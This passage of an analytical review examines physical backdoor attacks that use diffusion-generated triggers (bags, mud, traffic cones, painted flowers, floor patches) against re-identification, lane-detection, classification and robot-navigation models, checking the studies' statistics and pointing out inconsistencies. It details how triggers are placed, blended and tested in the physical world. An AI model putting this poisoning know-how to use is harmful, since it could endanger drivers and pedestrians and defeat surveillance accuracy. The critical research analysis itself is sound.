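| s(t) | a scaling factor that sets how strong the correction is at step t |
| L | the loss described above |
| y | the true identity of the person in the photograph |
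| F | the re-identification model |
| x̂₀ | the predicted clean image |
| ∇ | the gradient with respect to zₜ: for each number in zₜ, how fast L would rise if that number rose slightly |

The plus sign is there because the program subtracts the estimated noise from the picture. Adding the gradient to the noise therefore means subtracting it from the picture, which lowers the loss.

Here is a made-up example for a single number in the compressed picture. Let aₜ be 0.64, so that √aₜ = 0.8 and √(1 − aₜ) = 0.6. If the number in zₜ is 1.1 and the estimated noise is 0.5, the clean value is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.0. Suppose the gradient is 0.4, meaning that a higher number would make the person harder to recognise, and s(t) is 0.25. The corrected noise is then 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the clean value drops to (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.925. The program makes this correction for every number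 in the compressed picture and repeats it at later steps.

The guidance loss measures only whether the person is still recognisable. It doesn't compare the bag with a real one, although the paper presents guidance as a way to make generated bags look more real. Guidance may do this indirectly, because the re-identification model was trained on pictures of pedestrians and may be more confident about images that resemble them. But a smaller or fainter bag would also lower the loss, because it would hide less of the person. Real bags set off the backdoor more often when the researchers used guidance, but that result doesn't show which effect was responsible.

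The guidance, which the researchers call "training-free", requires no training of the diffusion model. But the re-identification model can only give a probability to an identity it has already learned, so someone must have trained it on the people in the photographs.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) also uses a second model during denoising, but its trigger is a fixed, invisible pattern. The pipeline adds this pattern to the compressed picture partway through denoising and tunes it against a classifier whose weights don't change. The pattern doesn't correspond to any real object, so an attacker could not simply place it in front of a camera.

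### Ranking positions on the road

A person's arm largely determines where a bag can go, but a patch of mud could be anywhere on a road. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DBALD, a method that calculates where to put the trigger. The attack targets models that find lane markings in pictures from a car's camera. Mud or a traffic cone on the road is meant to make the model miss the lanes, shift them sideways or rotate them. The paper uses "candidates" to mean possible positions for the trigger within a picture, not possible trigger objects.

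A separate model outlines the road, and the pipeline lists roughly 100 to 400 candidate positions on it. To rank them, it needs a trained lane-detection model with the same design as the one under attack. It calculates how sensitive that model's error is to each pixel:

M(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼₖ|

Here xᵢⱼₖ is the value of colour channel k at the pixel in row i and column j, and L is now the lane-detection model's error. The derivative measures how quickly the error changes when that colour value changes. Increases and decreases both count because the score uses absolute values. If the derivatives for red, green and blue are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the pixel scores 0.6. The pipeline then picks the candidate position where the scores are highest.

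The ranking uses the error in deciding whether a lane exists if the attacker wants lanes to disappear, and the error in the lane's coordinates if the attacker wants to shift or rotate them. The best position can therefore differ between goals, and it also differs between lane-detection models.

This ranking shows where small changes would disturb a model without a backdoor, but the attacker needs to know where a new model will most easily learn to recognise the trigger, which is slightly different. Liao and colleagues justify using the ranking partly with earlier work on trigger position, including the face-recognition study in which earrings failed as triggers at the edge of the face. When they examined the trained models, about 47% of the sensitivity was in the trigger region with ranked positions and 44% with random ones, a small difference in the expected direction.

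The more useful test compares attack success at ranked positions with attack success at random ones. The researchers ran it with the mud trigger on two lane-detection models, LaneATT and RESA.

| Attacker's goal | LaneATT, random | LaneATT, ranked | RESA, random | RESA, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes disappear | 81.0 | 81.7 | 74.2 | 78.2 |
| Lanes rotate | 70.2 | 73.5 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| Lanes shift sideways | 68.5 | 74.2 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
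| Average | 73.2 | 76.4 | 67.3 | 73.4 |

*Attack success rate in per cent. For disappearance, this is the share of lanes that vanish. For the other goals, it is the share of lane points within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them.*

Ranking raised average attack success by about 3 points on LaneATT and 6 on RESA. The paper reports the RESA gain as 6.77 points, but the rates in its table give an average gain of 6.10. The table has one figure for each combination and no margin of error, so the gain of less than one point for disappearing lanes on LaneATT may be chance. The other five results are all gains of about 3 to 7.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

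Mud in a sensitive place might also cause mistakes in a model with no backdoor, which could explain some of the gain. But the largest gains were for shifted lanes, where a random mistake would rarely put the points where the attacker wants them. This makes it more likely that the backdoor itself improved, although testing the same pictures on a clean model would give stronger evidence.

Ranking also helps an attacker more when they know the target model's design. When Liao and colleagues attacked RESA using positions ranked with LaneATT, the success rate for shifting the lanes was 71.5%, only two points above random placement. Ranking the positions with RESA itself gave a gain of 7.5 points. On a real road, the car's movement adds another difficulty, because a cone that starts in the best position in the picture will be somewhere else in it a moment later.

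Another recent attack puts the trigger where the model is least sensitive. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, add graffiti to walls and barriers in pictures for a model that answers questions about driving scenes. They want to leave cars, pedestrians and other things that matter for driving untouched. Graffiti alone had average success rates of only 30% on the smaller version of the model and 12% on the larger one. The full attack, which also translates the question into another language, succeeded far more often, but translation alone did about as well.

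The weak graffiti result fits the idea that a trigger works better in a sensitive position, but it is poor evidence for it. The researchers attribute the result to the part of the model that processes images, which they kept fixed during training. The test also seems to have been small, because every success rate at a single poisoning rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test inputs.

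### Keeping the rest of the picture intact

After choosing a position, the pipeline has to paint the trigger without damaging the picture around it. The graffiti attack does this by combining two pictures:

x′ = x · (1 − M) + G · M

In this formula, x is the original photograph, G is the diffusion model's version and M is a mask, equal to 1 where the graffiti goes and 0 elsewhere. Every pixel outside the mask comes from the original, so the diffusion model can't alter a car or a lane marking there. But the two pictures may not match at the edge of the mask.

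Liao and colleagues use a looser form of masked editing, adapted from an image editing system called UltraEdit. It alternates between denoising steps that change only the masked region, with everything outside restored to the original, and steps that change the whole picture. The unrestricted steps let the model blend the mud into the surrounding road, but they can also distort things near the mask. In the paper's examples without further safeguards, lane markings bend and a vehicle loses part of its body.

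Bent lane markings are a particular problem in this task. They look odd to anyone checking the data, and they could interfere with training because the lane-detection model can learn partly from the bent markings in the poisoned images instead of from the mud.

The researchers therefore add two losses to the denoising. The first is the mean squared difference between the edited and original pixels on the lane markings:

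L_lane = average of (edited pixel − original pixel)² over the lane markings

The lane loss is zero if a marking stays unchanged and grows quickly as the marking changes. The second loss covers the surroundings, such as other vehicles, and uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. SSIM is less sensitive to small differences than a pixel-by-pixel comparison, since a slight change in brightness affects it less than a missing wheel. A higher SSIM means that two pictures are more alike, so the program has to raise it while lowering the lane loss.

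Both losses act through their gradients, much like the re-identification score in *DiffPhysBA*. At each step, the program decodes the picture, computes the losses and adjusts the noise estimate to reduce them. Unlike the re-identification score, these losses compare the picture directly with the original photograph, so it is clearer what they preserve. When the researchers removed the lane loss, the score from a detector of generated images rose from about 2.5 to 12, and without the surroundings loss it rose to about 14.5. The losses therefore make the editing harder to detect, but these figures don't measure whether they make the backdoor stronger.

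The process takes about six seconds per picture, compared with one second for the older methods in the study. An attacker only has to do this once, before training, so the extra time is unlikely to matter much.

The lane experiments also give more direct evidence about trigger size than the comparison between edited and generated tennis balls, because the researchers varied the size within one method. When the mask was a quarter of its usual width, attack success at shifting lanes on LaneATT fell from 74% to 32%. When it was 25% wider than usual, success was 71%. Liao and colleagues attribute this slight drop to the larger patch distorting the scene and making the model less accurate in general. A small tennis ball in an edited photograph may therefore weaken the attack, but a larger trigger is not always better.

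## Does a generated trigger still work after printing and photographing?

Generated triggers usually still work after printing and photographing in the tests published so far, although those tests are small. A backdoor that works on edited image files can fail once a camera takes the picture. The simplest way to check is to print the edited images and photograph them, which requires no real objects or volunteers. Researchers can also test invisible triggers this way to compare painted objects with older attacks.

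### What a printer and a camera change

A printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show, so a bright red flower usually comes out duller. The printer also builds the picture from small dots of ink, which blend neighbouring pixels together. In the photograph, glare from the paper can wash out part of the picture. Poor focus or an unsteady hand causes blur, and dim light adds noise. The trigger's size and position depend on the distance and framing, and a tilted phone turns a square into a trapezium. The phone usually saves the photograph in a compressed format such as JPEG, which discards fine detail.

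Different triggers are vulnerable to different changes. Wang and colleagues simulated blur, compression and noise on image files, using ResNet-18 classifiers trained on dog photographs at a poisoning rate of 5%. They compared VSSC with a fixed *BadNets*-style patch, a small black-and-white grid pasted onto each picture. The grid worked every time on undistorted files. Light blur cut its success to 2%, while heavy compression and noise left it at 100%. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so a fine grid becomes a nearly uniform grey, whereas a red flower remains a red blob. WaNet, an attack that bends the whole picture very slightly, kept 95% success under blur but fell to 1% under compression and 3% under noise. VSSC's painted objects reached 98% under blur, 89% under compression and 83% under noise.

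Simulations like these don't predict very well whether a trigger will work in print. On VGG19-BN, the grid still worked on 92% of dog images after the same light blur, but it failed on every dog print. Printing applies all the changes at once, and it may also have blurred the images more than the simulation did, since the grid also failed on digital files when the researchers increased the blur.

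Movement of the trigger also matters, as Li, Zhai and colleagues showed in the 2021 paper whose printing procedure Wang and colleagues followed. To address this, Li, Zhai and colleagues randomly transformed the poisoned images during training, for example by flipping or shrinking them, so that the model would learn the trigger in many forms. VSSC's painted flowers already have some of this variety. The fixed grid had some protection too, since Wang and colleagues trained all their classifiers with random cropping and flipping. A grid with larger squares might still have survived printing much better, so this grid's failure doesn't show that every pasted patch would fail.

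### 42 dogs and 30 plates of food

From each class, Wang and colleagues printed three pictures containing the trigger, then photographed the prints with an iPhone 12 in natural light from 30 to 40 centimetres away. In the June 2024 revision, with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was 97.62% on dogs and 93.33% on food. The rates for the fixed patch were 0.00% and 6.67%.

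The test was too small to justify the decimal places in the success rates. Without the attacker's chosen class, the 15 dog breeds give 14 × 3 = 42 prints and the 11 kinds of food give 10 × 3 = 30, so the two rates are 41 of 42 and 28 of 30. If each print counts as an independent trial, the 95% intervals are roughly 88 to 100% for dogs and 79 to 98% for food. The patch's zero out of 42 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Chance could easily explain the gap between dogs and food, but the gap between painted objects and the patch is far too large to be chance.

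| Network and poisoning rate | Dogs: red flower | Dogs: fixed patch | Food: nuts | Food: fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 5% | 41 | 0 | 28 | 2 |
| ResNet-18, 10% | 40 | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| VGG19-BN, 5% | 38 | 0 | 29 | 0 |

*Number of prints that received the attacker's label, out of 42 for dogs and 30 for food, worked out from the published percentages.*

The result holds for two networks and two poisoning rates, so it doesn't depend on one training run. But all the prints were photographed with the same model of phone, at close range and in good light, so the intervals don't account for a worse camera or a darker room.

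The dog results hardly changed between versions of the paper, but the food results changed a lot. In a 2023 version, with strawberries as the trigger and a 10% poisoning rate, 24 of 30 food prints worked. The revision used nuts, and all 30 worked. Nuts had beaten strawberries by only a few points on image files, so the choice of object may matter more after printing, although changes to the pipeline could also have helped. In an earlier set of results, SSBA, an invisible trigger that hides a message in the pixels, worked on 77% of food prints at a 5% poisoning rate, compared with 63% for VSSC. On food at a 10% poisoning rate, a setting reported in both the earlier results and the revision, SSBA fell from 43% to 17%.

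The dog prints also help address the previous section's concern that a classifier might learn a faint trace left by the image editing model instead of the painted object. Printing destroyed most faint patterns. With ResNet-18 at a 10% poisoning rate, SSBA's hidden message worked on none of the 42 dog prints in the revision, and a trigger that slightly coarsens the colours worked on two. A backdoor that relied on an equally faint editing trace should have failed too. The test can't rule out a broader side effect of editing, such as softer light across the picture, because that could survive printing.

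### Prints in front of an object detector

The revision repeats the test with object detection, in which a model draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels them. The attacker wants the model either to miss objects or to give them all one chosen label. VSSC painted a beach ball or a lemon into the pictures.

| Trigger | Disappear: file | Disappear: print | Mislabel: file | Mislabel: print |
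|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach ball (VSSC) | 61.2 | 58.8 | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| Lemon (VSSC) | 70.1 | 59.2 | 87.8 | 94.1 |
| Chessboard patch | 49.3 | 0.0 | 69.9 | 5.9 |
| Stripes across the picture (SIG) | 92.0 | 41.6 | 94.4 | 75.6 |
| Hidden message (SSBA) | 91.9 | 0.0 | 72.6 | 1.3 |

*Attack success rate in per cent on the detector Faster R-CNN, at a poisoning rate of 10%.*

Most of the printed rates are multiples of 1/238, so the test probably covered 238 objects. That is a better sample than 42, though several objects may share one print. The painted triggers lost at most 11 points when printed.

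Wang and colleagues conclude that the other attacks fail after printing, but with the stripe trigger, the detector still mislabelled about three quarters of the objects. A painted object therefore isn't the only kind of trigger that can survive printing. Broad stripes survive blur better than a fine grid, and shifts in framing matter less because the stripes cover the whole picture. On the classification task, however, the same kind of stripes worked on only 2 of 42 dog prints with VGG19-BN, so their success on the detector may not carry over to other models.

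### When clean prints go wrong too

WaNet, an older attack, had an attack success rate nearly as high as VSSC's on the dog prints, but its model also misclassified most prints that had no trigger. With ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded on 32 of 42 prints (76.19%), and clean accuracy was 14 of 42 (33.33%).

The published figures don't show which wrong labels those 28 prints received, so it is unclear how much of the 76% is due to the trigger. If the errors were spread evenly over the 14 wrong breeds, about two clean prints would have the attacker's label. The false activation rate would then be 5%, and the trigger would account for most of the attack's success. If all 28 had the attacker's label, the false activation rate would be 67%, and adding the trigger would raise it by only nine or ten points.

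WaNet's result on food could plausibly come from a broken model rather than a working backdoor. At a 10% poisoning rate, its attack success on prints was 96.67% (29 of 30) and its clean accuracy was 3.33% (1 of 30). A broken model that gave every print the attacker's label would score 100% and 0%. Wang and colleagues don't report how often prints without the trigger get the attacker's label, which is needed to tell the two apart.

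For VSSC, clean accuracy sets an upper limit on the false activation rate, because a print that the model labels correctly can't also receive the attacker's label. In the 2023 results at a 10% poisoning rate, the model labelled 81% of the clean dog prints correctly, so at most 19% were false activations. Attack success was 95%, at least 76 points higher than the false activation rate. The evidence is weaker for strawberries, where clean accuracy on prints was 63% and attack success was 80%, so the difference is at least 43 points.

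The revision makes this check harder. With ResNet-18 at a 10% poisoning rate, its print results list VSSC's clean accuracy as 88.00% for dogs and 80.93% for food. Neither figure is possible with 42 or 30 prints, and both exactly match VSSC's clean accuracy on unprinted files. The other attacks' figures do fit those print counts. The table therefore seems to compare VSSC's clean accuracy on unprinted files with the other attacks' clean accuracy on prints, which would favor VSSC because printing generally lowers clean accuracy. VSSC's attack success rates fit the number of prints, so this problem doesn't affect them.

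Clean accuracy can't rule out that a model without a backdoor would also predict the target breed when the flower is present, for example because the flower hides part of the dog's face. With 15 breeds, such errors are unlikely to produce one particular breed often, but testing a clean model on photographs of the same prints would have been an easy way to check.

### A flat print and a real scene

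In May 2024, a month before the revision, *DiffPhysBA* described diffusion-based attacks as "still in the exploratory phase" and gave VSSC as the example. Its objection is that printing a picture and photographing it again only simulates distortion and leaves out the changes in viewpoint that occur in a three-dimensional scene.

This is a good objection because a print shows an object from only one view. When someone walks past several cameras with a shoulder bag, one camera may record the front of the bag, another its narrow edge, and a third only the strap because an arm covers the rest. In a 2023 version of their study, Wang and colleagues also tilted the phone by 45 degrees for comparison, but that only squashes the flat picture. It doesn't show the other side of the flower, move its shadow or put a leaf in front of it.

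Printing also doesn't close the main domain gap, which is between generated and real objects. The printed flower is still a generated one, so if generated flowers differ from real ones in a way that matters to the classifier, the print will too. A high score shows that the backdoor still works after the trigger is printed and photographed with a phone, but not that a real flower would activate it.

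*DiffPhysBA* is less fair to Wang and colleagues' work. It cites the 2023 paper under its original title and says the physical test consisted "solely" of prints. That is wrong for at least one 2023 version, which also used 60 to 100 photographs of real trigger objects for each dataset and trigger. These were easy to miss because they appeared in a short passage on how well the attack generalises to pictures from outside the dataset. The June 2024 revision made the difference much clearer by separating a "digital-to-physical" scenario, which used prints, from a "physical" one, which used real objects. It also added object detection and face verification (deciding whether two portraits show the same person), with photographs of real triggers for both.

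*DiffPhysBA* also criticizes VSSC for relying heavily on a pre-trained diffusion model to generate candidate triggers, which are filtered later. This second criticism is weaker because *DiffPhysBA* relies on a pre-trained diffusion model too, though it steers the output instead of filtering it afterwards.

### A pattern made to be printed

In the tests above, the print is a substitute for a real object. Huang and colleagues instead print the trigger itself, the floor patch, in their diffusion-guided backdoor attack (DGBA). They test it on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot often used in navigation experiments. As the robot drives through a real room, its camera records the patch from changing distances and angles. This answers part of the objection in *DiffPhysBA*, although a floor patch is flat and has no hidden side.

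A neural network called a policy controls the robot. It uses the camera picture and the laser readings to choose a speed and a rate of turning. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulator and gradually coming to prefer those that earn more reward. The backdoored policy should drive the robot to its goal as usual, but make it turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight at an obstacle when the patch is in view.

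A poisoned photograph teaches a classifier through its wrong label, but a robot's experience has no labels. Huang and colleagues therefore add an extra loss that compares the robot's movement with the one the attacker wants:

ℓ = ((v − v\*) / v_max)² + ((w − w\*) / w_max)²

Here v is the speed and w the turning rate that the policy outputs when the patch is in view. The starred values are the attacker's targets, and dividing by the maximum values puts the speed and turning terms on the same scale. If the attacker wants the robot to stop, both targets are zero. The loss is then 0.25 for a robot driving straight at half its top speed and 0.01 for one driving straight at a tenth of it.

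The diffusion model takes the current camera image and generates a patch to place in it. It is trained to minimise the usual noise-prediction error plus the same loss ℓ, which favours patches that make the policy misbehave. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the diffusion model, so the two adapt to each other.

The attack poisons only 5% of the training steps, and it picks them by their advantage:

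A = R − V

R is an estimate of the reward the robot collects from that step onwards, and V is a second network's prediction of that reward. If the prediction was 5 and the robot collected 2, the advantage is −3. Steps with a large positive or negative advantage have the most influence on what the policy learns, so these steps receive a patch.

On the real robot, the researchers compare a printed patch with TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets, three earlier attacks on reinforcement learning that others developed mainly in simulation. Attack success is the share of runs in which the robot makes the movement the attacker chose after the patch comes into view.

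| Attack | PPO: attack success | PPO: reaches goal without patch | TRPO: attack success | TRPO: reaches goal without patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 91.1 | – | 93.4 |
| TrojDRL | 34.5 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 82.5 |
| BadRL | 57.0 | 87.3 | 46.5 | 88.2 |
| SleeperNets | 21.3 | 88.7 | 11.9 | 87.9 |
| DGBA | 83.5 | 89.1 | 76.3 | 90.7 |

*Per cent of runs on the real robot. PPO and TRPO are two standard methods of reinforcement learning.*

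DGBA has the highest attack success with both training methods and lowers the robot's normal performance by only two or three points. With PPO, raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased attack success to 88.7%. At 15%, attack success rose by less than one more point, while the share of normal runs that reached the goal fell to 81.6%.

The researchers also removed or replaced one part of the method at a time. Attack success fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch instead of the diffusion model, to 56.7% without simulated camera changes during training, and to 51.6% with randomly chosen training steps, so all three parts seem to matter. The result for camera changes agrees with a 2021 finding by Li, Zhai and colleagues that a trigger works better in the physical world if its appearance varies in training.

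### Is the diffusion model responsible?

The main evidence for using a diffusion model is the drop to 43.4% when one patch replaces many, but there is no comparison with varied patches made another way, such as random arrangements of coloured blocks or a hundred slightly altered copies of one design. If those also reached 80%, the benefit would come from variety, and a diffusion model would be an unnecessarily complicated way to get it.

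More than variety changed between the two versions. The diffusion model's patches are tuned against the policy during training, but Huang and colleagues don't describe how they chose the single patch or whether they tuned it too, so it may have been a poor one. BadRL also uses a fixed trigger and picks out influential training steps. With the same simulated camera changes, it reached 57.0%, almost 14 points better than DGBA with its fixed patch.

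The paper also doesn't explain where the example patches used to train the diffusion model come from, or measure how much the generated patches differ. They could be varied or near-copies of one effective design. Printing several generated patches and testing each on the robot would help show which.

Huang and colleagues explain the benefit of variety by the laser readings, which the attacker can't control. They claim that training on many patches makes the attack less sensitive to changes in these readings:

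Var(average loss over many patches) ≤ Var(loss with one fixed patch)

where Var is the variance as the laser readings change. The paper states this inequality without proving it, and it isn't true in general. Suppose there are two possible laser readings and two patches. Patch A has a loss of 0.2 with either reading, so its variance is zero. Patch B has a loss of 0 with the first reading and 0.8 with the second. Averaged over the two patches, the loss is 0.1 with the first reading and 0.5 with the second, a variance of 0.04. Using only patch A would have been steadier.

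A weaker claim is true for a given policy: the variance of the average loss can't exceed the average of the patches' separate variances, which here are 0 and 0.16, with an average of 0.08. So mixing patches is a reasonable precaution if the attacker doesn't know which patch is steady. But the robot encounters only the patch on the floor, and the inequality doesn't cover how that individual patch behaves. Low variance also doesn't imply success, since an attack that fails every time is steady too.

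The experiments don't isolate the laser scanner's role. Huang and colleagues could have trained a policy that uses only the camera, or fed the robot the same laser readings on every run. If fixed patches did just as badly under those conditions, the laser readings couldn't be the reason, and the ordinary difficulties of photographing a patch on the floor would be a simpler explanation.

The paper also describes its simulated camera changes inconsistently. The main text lists changes in scale, perspective, rotation, lighting and colour, as well as partly covering the patch. The more detailed appendix leaves out perspective, rotation and colour. Its change of scale shrinks or enlarges the patch and then returns it to its original size, which alters its sharpness but not how large it appears. If the appendix is accurate, the patch had the same size, angle and position in every training picture,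 yet the real robot still responded to it. One possible reason is that a robot takes many pictures as it moves towards the patch, so it has more chances than a still camera to take a few that resemble the training pictures closely enough.

### How many runs, and how much access?

Huang and colleagues don't report how many times the robot drove the route, so even the large differences are hard to judge. With 40 runs per attack, DGBA's 83.5% and BadRL's 57.0% would be about 2.7 standard errors apart, a gap unlikely to be due to chance, but with 10 runs they would be only about 1.4 apart. The number of runs matters more for the small differences, such as the gain of less than one point from raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 15%.

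The success rate also combines movements of very different difficulty. Robots often drive straight ahead or turn left without any backdoor, and reaching the goal may require it, so a robot that turns left at the patch might have turned left there anyway. The share of normal runs that reach the goal doesn't measure this, because a robot can turn left and still arrive. As with WaNet, a false activation rate would help. The researchers could have measured it by counting how often the robot makes the same movement at the same spot with no patch, or with an unrelated piece of coloured paper on the floor.

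The paper's description of the attacker is harder to reconcile with its method. The attacker supposedly can only insert patches into a small fraction of the training data and can't change the reward. But if the owner trains the robot as usual and the reward is the same with or without a patch, there is no reason for the policy to turn left when a patch appears.

The policy learns to turn left from the extra loss ℓ, which only someone who runs the training can add. The published procedure starts from a finished policy, collects new runs with it, computes the advantages, updates the policy's weights with ℓ, and tunes the diffusion model against the result. An attacker would need access to the policy and the ability to retrain it.

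This extra access probably doesn't explain DGBA's whole lead, because the version with one fixed patch seems to have used the same access and still reached only 43.4%. But it changes who could carry out the attack, since the experiments fit an attacker who trains a robot's policy and passes it on with the backdoor already inside, as in *BadNets*, much better than one who can only tamper with 5% of someone else's data.

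## Do real objects set off a backdoor learned from generated images?

Real objects usually set off the backdoor, but less reliably than tests on image files suggest. In four studies, researchers trained models on triggers generated by a diffusion model, then tested them on photographs of the real objects. Success rates were mostly between 57% and 95%, but the studies define success so differently that this range means little by itself. None reports how often a model without a backdoor gives the attacker's output for the same photographs.

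### Flowers, nuts, tennis balls and books

Wang and colleagues collected 100 photographs for each of four real objects, showing dogs with a red flower or harness and food with nuts or strawberries. They took more than 70% of the photographs with an iPhone 12 and found the rest on social media. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the photograph the attacker's label, "Maltese dog" for dogs and "bread" for food.

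| Real object | 5% poisoned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower | 65 / 65 | 79 / 74 | 83 / 83 | 89 / 88 |
| Harness | 61 / 68 | 70 / 74 | 79 / 83 | 83 / 85 |
| Nuts | 60 / 59 | 71 / 68 | 80 / 75 | 81 / 100 |
| Strawberry | 62 / 61 | 69 / 70 | 72 / 72 | 83 / 100 |

*Attack success rate in per cent, for ResNet-18 / VGG19-BN.*

For 65 successes in 100 photographs, the 95% interval is about 55% to 74%, so the differences between objects at a 5% poisoning rate could easily be chance. The effect of the poisoning rate is much clearer, since success rises along every row.

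The two scores of 100% are strange. On VGG19-BN, the scores for both food triggers rise by at least 25 points when the poisoning rate goes from 20% to 30%, compared with 1 and 11 points on ResNet-18. Perhaps the more heavily poisoned model had begun to label almost any food "bread". Testing it on photographs of food without nuts or strawberries would have settled this, but Wang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for real photographs in this task.

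Yang and colleagues used more cameras (seven phones and a compact camera) and took more photographs. They photographed dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs with a tennis ball (606 pictures), with a book (292) and with neither (332). The paper gives the book total as 238, but its counts for the five classes add up to 292. When the training set contained edited images, real tennis balls set off the backdoor in 80.5% of photographs at a 5% poisoning rate and 81.7% at 10%. Real books set it off in 66.5% at the 5% rate and 71.1% at 10%.

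These rates are probably too high, because they seem to include photographs of dogs, and "dog" is the attacker's chosen label. A dog beside a tennis ball then counts as a success even if the model ignores the ball. Only 442 of the tennis-ball pictures show something other than a dog, yet the published rates fit a total of 601. On that total, 81.7% is 491 successes. If the model labelled all 164 dogs correctly, its success rate on everything else was

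(491 − 164) / (601 − 164) ≈ 75%

The same correction lowers the book's 71% to about 66%.

Errors on the clean photographs limit how much of the remaining 75% could be false activation. At the 10% poisoning rate, the tennis-ball model misclassified about 70 clean photographs. Even if all of these were cats, bags, bottles or chairs labelled "dog", they would make up only about 29% of the photographs without dogs, so the ball must account for a large part of the attack's success.

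This check is much weaker for models that learned entirely from generated pictures. They classified only 56 to 64% of clean real photographs correctly, so in principle they could have labeled over half of the pictures without a dog or a ball as "dog". Their best result with a real ball, 94.8% at a 20% poisoning rate, may not be a genuine improvement on 81.7%.

### Lemons, beach balls and green glasses

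Wang and colleagues also photographed real objects for object detection and face verification. For detection, they collected 100 photographs with a lemon and 100 with a beach ball. They measured success over the other objects in these photographs, about 145 for each trigger. At a 10% poisoning rate, the detector YOLOv4 gave the attacker's label to 70% of the objects near a lemon and 74% of those near a beach ball. When the attack was meant to hide the objects, the detector missed 98% and 99% of them, respectively.

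The disappearance figures probably overstate the attacks' effect, because a detector also misses objects for ordinary reasons. With WaNet, the attack that bends the picture slightly, 41% of printed objects "disappeared" from YOLOv4. But the detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, fell only from 81% to 73%, so it may have missed many of those objects even without the attack.

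For faces, the test used 50 photographs of people with a trigger and 50 without. The researchers paired the photographs and counted how often the model wrongly matched a person wearing the trigger to the attacker's chosen identity. At a poisoning rate of only 1%, this happened 80.5% of the time with real green glasses and 91.6% of the time with real bandanas.

This measure may have a high floor. Two older attacks, WaNet and faint stripes across the picture, scored 47 to 49% on both files and prints. Two attacks that work so differently are unlikely to be half-effective to the same degree, so a model with no working backdoor might also score nearly 50%. With a floor of 48%, the green glasses would succeed in about 62% of the cases that chance leaves open:

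(80.5 − 48) / (100 − 48) ≈ 0.62

This is a guess from the pattern of results. Running the same pairs through a clean model would show whether it is right.

### A purple bag and the ten best matches

The *DiffPhysBA* test set has 2,478 photographs of 141 volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without a purple shoulder bag. An attack again succeeds if the attacker's chosen person is among the ten best matches. The researchers tested six re-identification models, training each on two collections of pedestrian pictures at a poisoning rate of 20%.

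| Model | Market-1501: file | Market-1501: real bag | MSMT17: file | MSMT17: real bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 96.4 | 94.4 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| ConvNext | 96.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 84.9 |
| AGW | 95.7 | 82.3 | 94.1 | 89.2 |
| BoT | 96.5 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 69.4 |
| PCB | 95.8 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 82.3 |
| HRNet-18 | 96.4 | 82.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 |

*Attack success rate in per cent. Market-1501 and MSMT17 are the training collections.*

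The attack succeeded less often with the real bag than on digital files, by an average of 12 percentage points for Market-1501 and 8 for MSMT17. Seven of the twelve success rates for the real bag are exact multiples of 1/268, so the researchers probably searched with 268 photographs of people carrying it. With 268 photographs, a success rate of 84% would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

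Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The abstract reports physical-world success above 90%, but only two of the twelve combinations exceed that rate. Swin's rate on MSMT17 is 85.6% in the main results but 83.2% in a later test of a defence. The text describes both BoT and PCB as close to 70%, although each has one rate near 70% and another above 80%. AGW and BoT have identical results on MSMT17 before the attack, which looks like a copying error.

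A bigger problem is that the attack counts as a success whenever the attacker's chosen person appears in the top ten, even if the right person does too. AGW, trained on MSMT17, put the chosen person in the top ten for 89% of the real-bag photographs and the right person for 21%. These add up to 110%, so both people appeared for at least 10% of the photographs. A human operator checking the ten pictures might still pick the right person.

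Counting a match anywhere in the top ten also makes accidental success more likely. If the stored pictures showed 141 people equally often and a model ranked them at random, the chosen person would appear in the top ten with a probability of about 1 − (140/141)¹⁰, or 7%. The actual rate of false activations could be higher, because re-identification models rely partly on clothes and bags. If the chosen person carries a purple bag in the stored pictures, a clean model may match them with other people who carry one. The researchers ran clean models on the same photographs but left the attack success column blank for those models.

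The models also performed poorly on these photographs before any attack. Clean Swin, trained on Market-1501, put the right person in the top ten for 61% of the photographs with the bag, and clean AGW did so for only 15%. A system that fails this often would be hard to use even without a backdoor.

### Cones and mud on closed roads

Liao and colleagues took 100 photographs on four closed roads, by day and by night, using two kinds of traffic cone with different shapes and colours. The attack was meant to shift the lanes sideways by 60 pixels, and the model LaneATT placed 57% of lane points within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. The rate was 74% with painted cones in ordinary daytime pictures.

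The published 57% is an average over lane points, so it doesn't show how many photographs the attack worked in. Every lane could have moved in 57 photographs and none in the rest, or about half of the points could have moved in every photograph. These two outcomes would have very different effects on a car.

The 57% may also understate how often the backdoor responded. On clean images from its usual test set, the backdoored LaneATT places only 74% of lane points within 20 pixels of the true lane. The same model is unlikely to be more precise when the attack makes it draw the lanes somewhere else. If clean accuracy fell to 60% on the closed roads, the attack might score only about 60% even if the backdoor responded every time. Liao and colleagues don't report clean accuracy on those roads.

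Digitally adding rain, blur and partial covering to the 100 photographs lowered the success rate to 45%, 48% and 49%, respectively. These drops remove between a seventh and a fifth of the successes, though the paper describes them as slight. In a smaller test with 50 photographs of real mud, the success rate was 62%.

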